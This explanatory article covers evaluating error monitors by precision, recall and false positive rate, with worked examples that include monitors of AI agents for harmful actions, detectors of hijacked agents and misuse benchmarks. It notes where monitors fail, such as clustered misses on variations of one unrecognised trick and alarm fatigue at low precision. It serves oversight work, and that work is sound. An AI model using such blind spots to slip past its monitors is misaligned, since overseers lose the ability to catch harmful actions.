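# Measuring classifiers and error monitors by precision, recall and false positive rate

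## The four outcomes and the rates computed from them

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or sick and healthy patients. A monitor is a binary classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of another system (the watched system) and either flags a case as having something wrong with it or lets it pass. The watched system can be an image classifier that reads road signs for a car, or an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software. Flagging a case can be right or wrong, and so can letting it pass, so each case has four possible outcomes. Most of the figures that people report about monitors come from counting these outcomes and dividing one count by a sum of counts.

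### From a score to a verdict

Most monitors first compute a numerical score for each case, and someone then sets a threshold above which the monitor flags the case. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that research on monitors for neural networks has mostly focused on the scores, although a monitor with good scores and a badly placed threshold can still leave the whole system unsafe. One of the simplest scores in their experiments is the highest probability that the watched classifier gives to any class. This score measures confidence, so low values are suspicious, and the scale has to be reversed if the monitor is to flag cases above the threshold.

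Every count and rate below is for a monitor at one threshold. Moving the threshold changes these figures, trading misses against false positives.

### The four outcomes

A case is positive if it is actually an error or a harmful act, and negative if it is not, regardless of the monitor's verdict. The label recording which it is comes from a ground-truth authority, meaning a person, panel, test or later outcome that everyone agrees to treat as correct. Medical researchers used to call this authority a "gold standard". According to Trevethan (2017), *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, they increasingly prefer "reference standard" because such standards can have faults of their own.

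Counting the cases with each combination of label and verdict gives a two-by-two table, called a confusion matrix or contingency table. For example, suppose a monitor watches 100,000 actions of an AI agent, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful (positive) | In order (negative) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives (TP) | 999 false positives (FP) | 1,079 |
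| Passed | 20 false negatives (FN), or misses | 98,901 true negatives (TN) | 98,921 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

In "false positive", "positive" refers to the monitor's verdict and "false" means the verdict is wrong. A false positive is therefore a harmless case that the monitor flagged. Harmless cases are negatives, so the 999 false positives are in the column of negatives. Likewise, a false negative is a positive that the monitor didn't flag. Some published tables have the verdicts in the columns and the truth in the rows, so it helps to check a table's layout before reading numbers from it.

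### Five rates and their denominators

| Rate | Formula | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | all cases | 98,981 / 100,000 = 98.98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | flagged cases | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | positives | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | positives | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | negatives | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |

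The miss rate is 1 minus the TPR, so either can be computed from the other. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positives, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%, and does not depend on the monitor.

Precision and TPR have the same numerator, the 80 harmful actions that the monitor caught, and people often confuse them. Someone reviewing a flag needs the precision, which is the probability that the flagged action was harmful, here 7.4%. Someone who wants to know how much harm the monitor misses needs the TPR, here 80%. Trevethan traces the mix-up to a fallacy called confusion of the inverse, such as inferring that a four-legged animal is probably a dog because a dog probably has four legs. Precision can't be calculated from the TPR alone, and he lists published medical tests for which the two differ widely. One test for shoulder pain detected 96% of the people who had the condition, but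 only 15% of its positive results were right. A test for peripheral artery disease detected only 45% of the people who had it, but all of its positive results were right.

The FPR and precision both depend on the number of false positives, but again their denominators differ. Even an FPR of 1% produces 999 wrong flags when there are 99,900 harmless actions, far more than the 80 correct flags. The ratio of wrong to correct flags depends on the base rate.

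Published figures often include only one or two of these rates. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that signals when the activity inside a neural network matches no pattern it has recorded. For a classifier of road signs, in conditions like those of training, the monitor gave no signal in 95.42% of cases. When it did signal, the classifier was wrong 54.54% of the time, which is a decent precision. Caught mistakes therefore made up about 2.5% of all cases (54.54% of the 4.58% that the monitor flagged). The monitor's TPR depends on how many mistakes the classifier made in total. If the classifier was wrong on 3% of the signs, the TPR would be about 83%. If it was wrong on 10%, the TPR would be about 25%.

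It is also easy to make one rate look good at the expense of another. A monitor that flags all 100,000 actions has a TPR of 100% and a precision of 0.1%. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* notes that a search engine can likewise achieve perfect recall, which is the search-engine name for the TPR, by returning every document for every query. The page adds that people searching the web want relevant results on the first page and have no interest in seeing every relevant document, while paralegals and intelligence analysts will tolerate many irrelevant results to avoid missing a relevant one. The operators of a monitor for harmful actions usually have more in common with the paralegals, provided they have enough staff to review the flagged actions.

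### Why accuracy misleads when errors are rare

A monitor can have high accuracy without catching anything. One that never flags an action would be right about the 99,900 harmless actions in the same 100,000 and miss the 100 harmful ones. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, compared with 98.98% for the monitor in this example.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Start from a monitor that never flags, and let it begin to flag. Each true positive turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and each false positive turns a right verdict into a wrong one. So, with N for the number of cases:

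accuracy of the monitor − accuracy of never flagging = (TP − FP) / N

The difference is above zero only if true positives outnumber false positives, that is, if precision exceeds 50%. In the example it is (80 − 999) / 100,000, a loss of 0.92 percentage points. Any monitor with a precision below 50% has lower accuracy than the silent monitor, however many harmful actions it catches. Accuracy also gives one missed harmful action the same weight as one needless check, so it is the wrong measure for an operator who would accept 999 needless checks to catch 80 harmful actions.

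The problem is much older than machine learning. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an overall accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6% for the first three months. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | All |
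|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That is a flaw in accuracy as a measure, and Finley's forecasts were still useful. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a TPR of 55%. When he forecast a tornado, one followed 28% of the time, compared with 1.8% across all cases.

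Search engines face about the same imbalance as the agent's monitor. According to Stanford NLP, over 99.9% of documents are normally irrelevant to a given query, which is why search researchers report precision and recall instead of accuracy.

Precision and recall also need a baseline for comparison. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, warns that all of these common measures are biased, and that a reader should know what chance or a trivial rule would score before being impressed by any of them. A monitor that flags cases at random will, on average, have a precision equal to the base rate. In the agent example the base rate is 0.1%, so a precision of 7.4% looks low but is 74 times what random flagging would give.

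### When the watched system is itself a classifier

Many monitors watch a system that is itself a classifier, so there are two classifiers, each with its own confusion matrix. Dang and colleagues define the monitor's correct output as 0 (pass) when the watched classifier's prediction agrees with the truth and 1 (flag) when it disagrees. The correct output is the same whatever kind of mistake the classifier made.

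Suppose the monitored classifier is a spam filter that handles 10,000 messages and gets 9,500 right. In the filter's own matrix, its 500 mistakes are 350 false positives (legitimate messages sent to the spam folder) and 150 false negatives (spam left in the inbox). Because the monitor is meant to detect mistakes, all 500 are positives in its matrix. The monitor flags 600 messages, of which 300 are mistakes.

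| | Filter wrong (positive) | Filter right (negative) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Passed | 200 | 9,200 | 9,400 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The monitor's precision is 300 / 600, or 50%. Its TPR is 300 / 500, or 60%, and its FPR is 300 / 9,500, or 3.2%. Its accuracy is 9,500 / 10,000, or 95%. A monitor that never flags would also have 95% accuracy, because it is right whenever the filter is right. The accuracy of such a useless monitor always equals that of the classifier it watches, so it rises as the classifier improves.

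The tie at 95% follows from the formula above, because a precision of exactly 50% makes the difference zero. With only two classes, spam and not spam, the tie also has a practical meaning. Automatically reversing every flagged verdict fixes 300 mistakes and spoils 300 correct verdicts, so the filter's accuracy stays at 95%. If a person instead reads the 600 flagged messages and corrects the wrong verdicts without making any mistakes, 200 errors remain and overall accuracy rises to 98%. The monitor's accuracy measures how useful its flags are for automatic reversal, and few people use monitors that way.

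Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, treat monitors this way and give an example with higher stakes than spam. Their monitor watches a pedestrian detector in a simulated car, and they count an image as an error if the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there or misses one who is.

In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes, altered the brightness of the test images to make the task harder, and tried two simple monitors. They reported their results as shares of all cases, from which the usual rates can be calculated. One monitor used features from a separate network (an auto-encoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images). Mistakes that it caught made up 18.4% of all cases, mistakes that it missed 14.0%, and correct predictions that it rejected 30.4%.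 This gives a TPR of about 57% and an FPR of about 45%. The other monitor used features from the watched network itself, and the corresponding shares were 7.4%, 25.1% and 15.4%. Its TPR and FPR were both about 23%, so it did no better than flagging predictions at random. Its precision was about 32%, roughly the same as the share of images that the network got wrong. Guerin and colleagues chose these monitors to illustrate a method of evaluation and did not claim that they were good.

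The same experiment shows the need to define "positive" before counting anything. Some researchers count every unusual input as a positive, whether or not the classifier gets it right. When Guerin and colleagues rescored the two monitors on finding the images with altered brightness, the auto-encoder monitor scored far higher on the hazards it removed. But classifiers can be right about unusual inputs and can also make mistakes on ordinary ones, so a monitor meant to catch errors should be scored with the errors as positives.

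### Other names, and two traps

Several fields use these rates under different names. "Recall" and "precision" come from document retrieval. *Evaluation*, a chapter in a textbook on that subject, traces them to Cleverdon's 1966 list of six measurable quantities, which also includes the time lag between a request and its answer.

| Term used here | Medicine | Information retrieval | Signal detection | Weather forecasting |
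|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | true positive | relevant document retrieved | hit | hit |
| False positive | false positive | irrelevant document retrieved | false alarm | false alarm |
| TPR | sensitivity | recall | hit rate | probability of detection |
| FPR | 1 − specificity | fall-out | false alarm rate | probability of false detection |
| Precision | positive predictive value | precision | (no common term) | 1 − false alarm ratio |

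Some papers swap the positive and negative classes. Dang and colleagues call unsafe predictions positive but mention that the opposite convention also exists. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers use that opposite convention. In *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023), the "type-1" task is to answer the original question and the "type-2" task is to say how confident one is in the answer. The two tasks correspond to a classifier and its monitor. A type-2 hit is high confidence in a correct answer, and a type-2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one, which would count as a miss for an error monitor.

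The swap can make a monitor look much better. If the spam filter's correct verdicts become the positives, the monitor's precision rises from 50% to 9,200 / 9,400, or 97.9%, and its TPR from 60% to 9,200 / 9,500, or 96.8%, even though it flags exactly the same messages.

The most confusing term is "false alarm rate". In signal detection it means the FPR, the share of negatives that the monitor flags. Elsewhere it means the share of flags that are false, which is 1 minus precision. For the agent's monitor, the first meaning gives 1% and the second gives 92.6%. For Finley's forecasts, the two figures are 2.6% and 72%.

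Meteorologists have had particular trouble with the term "false alarm rate". *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on weather warnings, gave the national rate for American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about one warning in four came true. By current convention that figure is the false alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that are false. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrected the term, along with the transposed headings of the paper's contingency table. It also reported a survey of articles in the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007, which found that 10 of the 26 that used "false alarm rate" or "false alarm ratio" did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested "probability of false detection" for the FPR and "probability of false alarm" for the ratio, but engineers who work on signal detection already use the latter for the FPR. Its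 other recommendation, to state explicitly how each figure was calculated, is safer.

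## How the rarity of errors determines precision

The monitor in the running example has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, but its precision is only 7.4% because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If half of all actions were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be nearly 99%. Precision therefore depends on the base rate of harmful actions as well as on the monitor, and anyone who knows the monitor's TPR and FPR can calculate it for any base rate.

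### The formula and its odds form

Let π stand for the base rate, which is also the probability that a case picked at random is an error. Precision is the probability that a case is an error, given that the monitor flagged it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives

P(error | flag) = P(error) × P(flag | error) / P(flag)

Here P(error) is π and P(flag | error) is the TPR. A flag can come about in two ways. Either the case is an error and the monitor catches it, which has probability π × TPR, or the case is in order and the monitor flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − π) × FPR. P(flag) is the sum of the two, so

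precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

For the running monitor this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%, the same figure that the counts gave.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A base rate of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the probability of a correct flag by the probability of a wrong one gives

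odds that a flag is right = odds of an error × TPR / FPR

The running monitor has a TPR/FPR ratio of 80, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80, from 1:999 to 80:999. The ratio stays the same at every base rate, but the odds it multiplies do not:

| Base rate | Correct flags per 100,000 actions | Wrong flags per 100,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 89.9% |
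| 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Precision reaches 50% when the odds of an error are 1 to 80, a base rate of about 1.2%. Well below that point, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate. The total number of flags hardly changes between the last two rows, so the reviewers read about as much but find a tenth as many harmful actions. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) likewise derives that precision approaches zero as the base rate does, unless the FPR is extremely small.

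### How low the false positive rate has to be

Rearranging the odds form gives the FPR that a target precision requires:

FPR = TPR × odds of an error × (1 − target precision) / target precision

For a precision of 50% at a base rate of 0.1%, the example monitor would need an FPR of 0.8 / 999, or about 0.08%, less than a tenth of its current rate. A precision of 90% would require an FPR of about 0.009%. Improving the TPR hardly helps. If the monitor caught every harmful action at its current FPR, precision would rise from 7.4% to only 9.1%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to 13.8%.

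*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose FPR is 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 56.5% and the ensemble 12.8%. The odds form implies that the ensemble's TPR was only about 6% higher in relative terms, far too little to offset its higher FPR.

The same problem arises in computer intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. (The paper misprints the two-thirds figure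 as "0.66%".) With a more realistic TPR of 0.7, the same FPR gives a precision of about 58%.

He then considered an FPR of 1 in 1,000. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, and so about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. One security officer could in principle investigate all of these, but Axelsson believed that with such low precision the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm. He had assumed the base rate himself, because he had found few figures on real intrusions, but the conclusion holds even if that rate is changed fairly substantially. With ten times as many intrusions, precision at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would still be below 17%.

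Axelsson also calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, which is close to 1 almost regardless of how good the detector is. In the running example, 99.98% of the actions that the monitor passes are harmless, which is only slightly higher than the 99.9% of all actions that are harmless.

### Why test sets give flattering figures

Researchers usually test monitors on collections where errors are common, because collecting enough real errors from ordinary traffic would take too long. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none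 of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors classifies sessions by which tools the agent used and by features such as session length. It caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. About half of the test sessions contained attacks, so its precision on the test set was roughly 80%. They calculate that its precision would be 7.6% at a base rate of 2%, and 0.4% at a base rate of 0.1%.

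The FPR also depended heavily on which clean sessions went into the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", clean sessions that are harder to tell from attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. To predict precision, an operator therefore needs to know what kinds of clean sessions the detector will see, as well as how many.

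When most cases in a test are errors, even a useless monitor gets high precision. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested ways of detecting whether an agent had silently failed at a customer service task. Only 64 of their 660 runs were successes, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 90%. One language model they used as a judge flagged 99% of the runs. Its precision must have been between 90% and 92%, although its scores ranked the runs no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif warn that precision stays low when failures are rare, and recommend using a failure monitor to rank runs for human review.

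*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise warns that benchmarks fix the base rate far above anything seen in deployment. A simple remedy is to state a realistic base rate and calculate precision for it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for monitors that must predict from the early, innocent-looking steps of a plan whether it will end in an unethical act. The test plans come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, which makes the base rate in the test 50%, but the paper reports precision at a base rate of 8%. Earlier studies found that roughly this share of user queries to deployed chatbots was malicious. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave.

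The odds form makes it possible to convert the published precisions to another base rate without knowing the FPRs. Going from 8% to 0.1% divides the odds by about 87, which gives the last column here:

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
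| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.3% | 87.8% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | cannot be calculated |

(The overall figures for a seventh model, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, are identical to those in the appendix for its plans about politics alone, which looks like a copying slip.)

*PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models in the table meets both conditions overall, though GPT-5.4 does on the academic plans. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct comes closest overall, with a precision of 89.2% when 8% of plans are unethical. If only one plan in a thousand were unethical, and its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

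GPT-5.4's 100% precision means that it flagged none of the ethical plans in the test. Its measured FPR was therefore zero, but a zero measured on a limited sample doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged none of 825 clean sessions, and they reported its FPR as at most 0.4% and its precision as at least 77% at a 2% base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.4% would reduce its precision to about 16%.

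### One detector in three pools

Most of the precisions above are calculated from a measured TPR and FPR. Checking such a calculation against real cases is harder, because someone has to know which of the flagged cases were errors. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to do this in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, using a dataset of economic announcements that a detector had built by scanning the prices of stock index futures for sudden moves. Official calendars gave the true dates, so they could tell which of the detected announcements had really happened.

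The detector had run on three pools of candidate dates, which differed greatly in how many contained a real announcement:

| Candidate dates | Base rate | Accepted by the detector | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

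The detector's measured precision on the third pool was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the formula. Someone who had validated it on the first two pools would have expected about 95.5%. Across all three pools combined, 41% of the accepted dates were real, which does not match the precision on any single pool.

The prediction was close partly because Huang and colleagues combined the FPR from theory with the third pool's own TPR, about 66%. In the first pool, the detector caught 90% of the announcements, and with that TPR the formula would have predicted a precision of about 23%. That is still much closer to the actual precision than 95.5%, so recalculating precision at the new base rate is worthwhile even without the close match. The study covers one type of detector and one financial instrument, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for other monitors.

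A programming mistake gave the detector an FPR of 36.1%. The detector compared price moves over two minutes with the typical size of a move over one second, without adjusting for the difference in time, so over a third of ordinary periods passed a test that looked strict. The first pool could not have exposed the mistake, because every date in it had a real announcement and none could be wrongly accepted. Testing a monitor only on known errors likewise cannot reveal its false positives. Huang and colleagues also simulated the faulty detector beside a corrected one with an FPR of 0.27%. At a base rate of 2%, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3% and the corrected one 88.2%.

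### When the watched system improves

A monitor's base rate can fall because the system it watches has improved. The spam filter described earlier was right about 95% of 10,000 messages, and its monitor had a TPR of 60%, an FPR of 3.2% and a precision of 50%. Suppose the filter's developers raise its accuracy to 99% and the monitor's TPR and FPR stay the same.

| | Filter 95% accurate | Filter 99% accurate |
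|---|---|---|
| Filter's mistakes | 500 | 100 |
| Mistakes flagged | 300 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts flagged | 300 | 313 |
| Monitor's precision | 50% | 16% |
| Mistakes missed | 200 | 40 |

The combined system is better because it now lets only 40 mistakes through. But a reviewer must read about six flagged messages to find one mistake, up from two. An operator who saw only the precision might conclude that the monitor had got worse. To keep its precision at 50%, the monitor would need to cut its FPR from 3.2% to 0.6%.

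The drop in precision matters most if software acts on the flags automatically. At 95% accuracy, reversing every flagged verdict left the filter's accuracy unchanged. At 99%, it would fix 60 mistakes but overturn 313 correct verdicts, lowering accuracy to 96.5%.

Bulgakov and Turchin propose a correction system of this kind for rare events such as cardiac arrest in hospital. A language model makes a prediction, and a second, simpler model reverses the prediction if it judges it to be wrong. In the terms used here, their condition for a gain in accuracy is

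share of predictions that are wrong × TPR > share of predictions that are right × FPR

which is the same as requiring a precision above 50%. In their worked example, the language model is right 70% of the time, and the second model catches 75% of the wrong predictions while also reversing 20% of the right ones. Accuracy rises to 78.5%. If the language model were right 90% of the time, the same second model would reduce its accuracy to 79.5%. The break-even point is about 79%, so the operator of such a system has to check the condition again whenever the first model improves.

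### Counting actions or sessions

All these figures also depend on what counts as one case. A monitor might score each action of an agent, while the people who respond to its flags deal with whole sessions. If one flagged action is enough to flag a session, and wrong flags occur independently, the share of clean sessions flagged is

FPR per session = 1 − (1 − FPR per action)^n

where n is the number of actions in a session. An FPR of 0.5% per action then flags about 22% of clean sessions with 50 actions, and 63% of those with 200. To keep the rate at 1% for sessions of 50 actions, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.02% per action.

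The base rate and the TPR change as well. Suppose the 100,000 actions in the running example make up 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each. The session figures depend on how the 100 harmful actions are spread out (again assuming independence):

| Unit counted | Positives | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 of 100,000 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Sessions, with one harmful action in each of 100 | 100 of 2,000 | 88 | 750 | 10.5% |
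| Sessions, with ten harmful actions in each of 10 | 10 of 2,000 | 10 | 786 | 1.3% |

In the second row, the monitor seems to catch 88% of harmful sessions, although it catches only 80% of harmful actions. Eight of those sessions count as caught only because the monitor flagged a harmless action in them. A reviewer who looks only at that action could clear the session and miss the harm.

In practice, wrong flags are rarely independent. They cluster because an unusual task or tool can set off the monitor repeatedly within one session. At a false positive rate of 0.5% per action, clean sessions of 50 actions average 0.25 wrong flags each, however the flags are distributed. If one session in 200 had every action flagged and the rest had no flags, only 0.5% of clean sessions would have a flag. If no session had more than one flag, the share would be 25%. Independent flags would give a share close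 to this upper limit.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports how much flags clustered for a monitor meant to detect agents leaking information. With a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would contain a flag if flags were independent, but the actual share was 59%. Clustering helped only a little, and a system that stopped the agent at the first flag would still have interrupted most episodes.

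Misses can also cluster, which makes the monitor worse than it would appear if we assumed they were independent. With a TPR of 80%, the chance of missing all ten harmful actions in a session would be about one in ten million if the misses were independent, but it could be as high as 20% if the ten actions are variations on one trick that the monitor doesn't recognise.

Measuring the rates per session directly is safer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, so its false alarm rate already accounts for clustering within sequences. *E-valuator* (2025) sets its threshold from the highest score in each calibration session, so the limit on false alarms applies to whole sessions of varying length. Abbasi and colleagues tested a released monitor called AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check each of an agent's actions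 and flags the session if any answer is suspicious. With one open model, it caught 84.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 22.1% of the others. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.3%.

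## Why precision requires labelled cases, and who can supply the labels

Every precision given so far came either from labelled cases or from a TPR and an FPR measured on such cases. An operator whose monitor is already running may have only a log of the cases it checked and the ones it flagged. The log shows how many cases the monitor flagged, but not how many of those flags were correct.

### Why counting flags is not enough

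The share of all cases that a monitor flags is

q = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

In the running example q is 1,079 / 100,000, or 1.079%. The operator can read q straight from the log, but the base rate, the TPR and the FPR are all unknown, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Precision equals π TPR / q, so it is unknown as well. Very different situations produce the same number of flags per 100,000 actions:

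| Situation | Harmful actions | TPR | FPR | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running monitor | 100 | 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 80 | 7.4% |
| Flagging at random, same agent | 100 | 1% | 1.08% | 1,079 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A sharper monitor, a worse agent | 1,200 | 83% | 0.08% | 1,079 | 1,000 | 92.7% |

Waiting longer doesn't help. A year of logs would fix q very exactly and leave the same three unknowns.

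Most logs also contain the text of each action, so someone could read the flagged actions and decide which were harmful. This gives the precision because the reader's decisions serve as ground-truth labels. A second language model could also supply labels by reading the flagged actions, although its labels may be less reliable than a person's.

### Which labels each rate needs

Precision needs labels on flagged cases only. A team that already investigates every flag can get it almost for free by recording each verdict.

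Those same labels nearly give the FPR. The wrong flags make up a share q × (1 − precision) of all cases, and dividing by the share of negatives gives

FPR = q (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

The base rate is still unknown, but it hardly affects the false positive rate (FPR) when errors are rare. With 999 wrong flags among 100,000 actions, the FPR is 1.00% if the base rate is 0.1%, 1.01% if it is 1%, and only 1.11% even if it is 10%.

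The TPR is much harder to measure. It equals q × precision / π, so halving the base rate π doubles it. Suppose reviewers have labelled all 1,079 flags and found 80 harmful actions. If the monitor missed 20 others, its TPR is 80%, and if it missed 320, its TPR is 20%. The two cases differ only in whether 0.02% or 0.32% of the 98,921 passed actions were harmful. To find out, someone has to label passed actions, nearly all of which are harmless.

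| Rate | Labels on flagged cases | Labels on passed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | needed | not needed |
| FPR | needed | a rough idea of the base rate is enough if errors are rare |
| TPR and miss rate | needed | needed |
| Base rate | needed | needed |
| Accuracy | needed | needed |

### Methods that seem to avoid labels

Several methods yield a precision for cases that nobody has labelled. Most of them use labels from somewhere else.

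The simplest method is to use the formula from the previous section, which gives precision from a known TPR, FPR and base rate. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) derive such a formula in *CAVA* for a monitor that detects annotation errors. Annotators look at a photograph and name a class it does not belong to ("not a truck"), which is quicker than naming the right one. An annotation is an error if it rules out the true class. The monitor flags an annotation when a classifier assigns the photograph to the class the annotator ruled out. If the classifier is wrong about a share e of photographs, the monitor catches 1 − e of the errors, which is its TPR. It flags a valid annotation only when the classifier wrongly picks the class that was ruled out. With M classes, the probability of this is e / (M − 1), which is the FPR. With ten classes, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, and errors in 4%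 of the annotations, the precision would be 77%.

The formula requires labels because e has to be estimated on photographs whose true classes are known. It also assumes that annotators who are right choose evenly among the wrong classes, and Mai and colleagues note that the choices are uneven in one set annotated by people. In their own experiments, they report precision measured with the true labels.

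An operator who trusts a TPR and an FPR from earlier tests can even recover the base rate from the log, by rearranging the equation for q:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, this gives a base rate of (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct value. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the tests had measured an FPR of 0.9% instead of 1%, the operator would have calculated a precision of 17% from the same log. An FPR of 1.05% would have given a precision of 2.7%, and one of 1.1% would have given a negative base rate.

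Calibrated scores offer another way to estimate precision. A monitor's scores are calibrated if each score matches the fraction of cases with that score that are errors, so that 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are errors. The average score of the flagged cases is then the expected precision. If three flagged cases have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is 60%.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so someone has to calibrate their scores first, which takes labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting a classifier's scores until the estimated performance matches the real performance on a labelled validation set, then applying the same adjustment to unlabelled data. Each class gets its own adjustment, because classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common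 classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction can get the overall accuracy right while making the gap between classes worse. An error monitor's positives are the rare class, so this problem affects estimates of its precision. Li and colleagues report that their method reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

All of these estimates depend on an assumption about what stays the same between the labelled cases and the new ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about how the data have changed, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works in every situation. Precision has the same problem. Suppose the share of actions flagged in the running example doubles, to 2.158%. At least two explanations fit that number. If a flagged action is as likely to be harmful as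 before, which is the assumption behind using calibrated scores, precision is still 7.4%. If the TPR and FPR are the same as before, the base rate must have risen to about 1.5%, and precision is now 54%.

Label-free estimates can also become less accurate over time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) finds that the error of its label-free estimate might grow in proportion to the time since the last labels. Its method therefore also estimates its own uncertainty, and requests true labels for the most uncertain cases once that uncertainty passes a threshold.

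Comparing several monitors on the same cases is the closest an analyst can get to measuring precision without labels. Three monitors can flag or pass a case in eight combinations, and the shares of these combinations give seven independent equations. If the monitors' mistakes are independent of each other given the truth about each case, there are also seven unknowns: the base rate and a TPR and FPR for each monitor. With only two monitors there are three equations and five unknowns, so the analyst needs further information, such as a prior estimate of some of the rates. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove that under standard independence assumptions their estimates approach the true values as the data grow. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) adapts methods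 from medical research, where the problem arose earlier, for example with conditions that only an autopsy could confirm.

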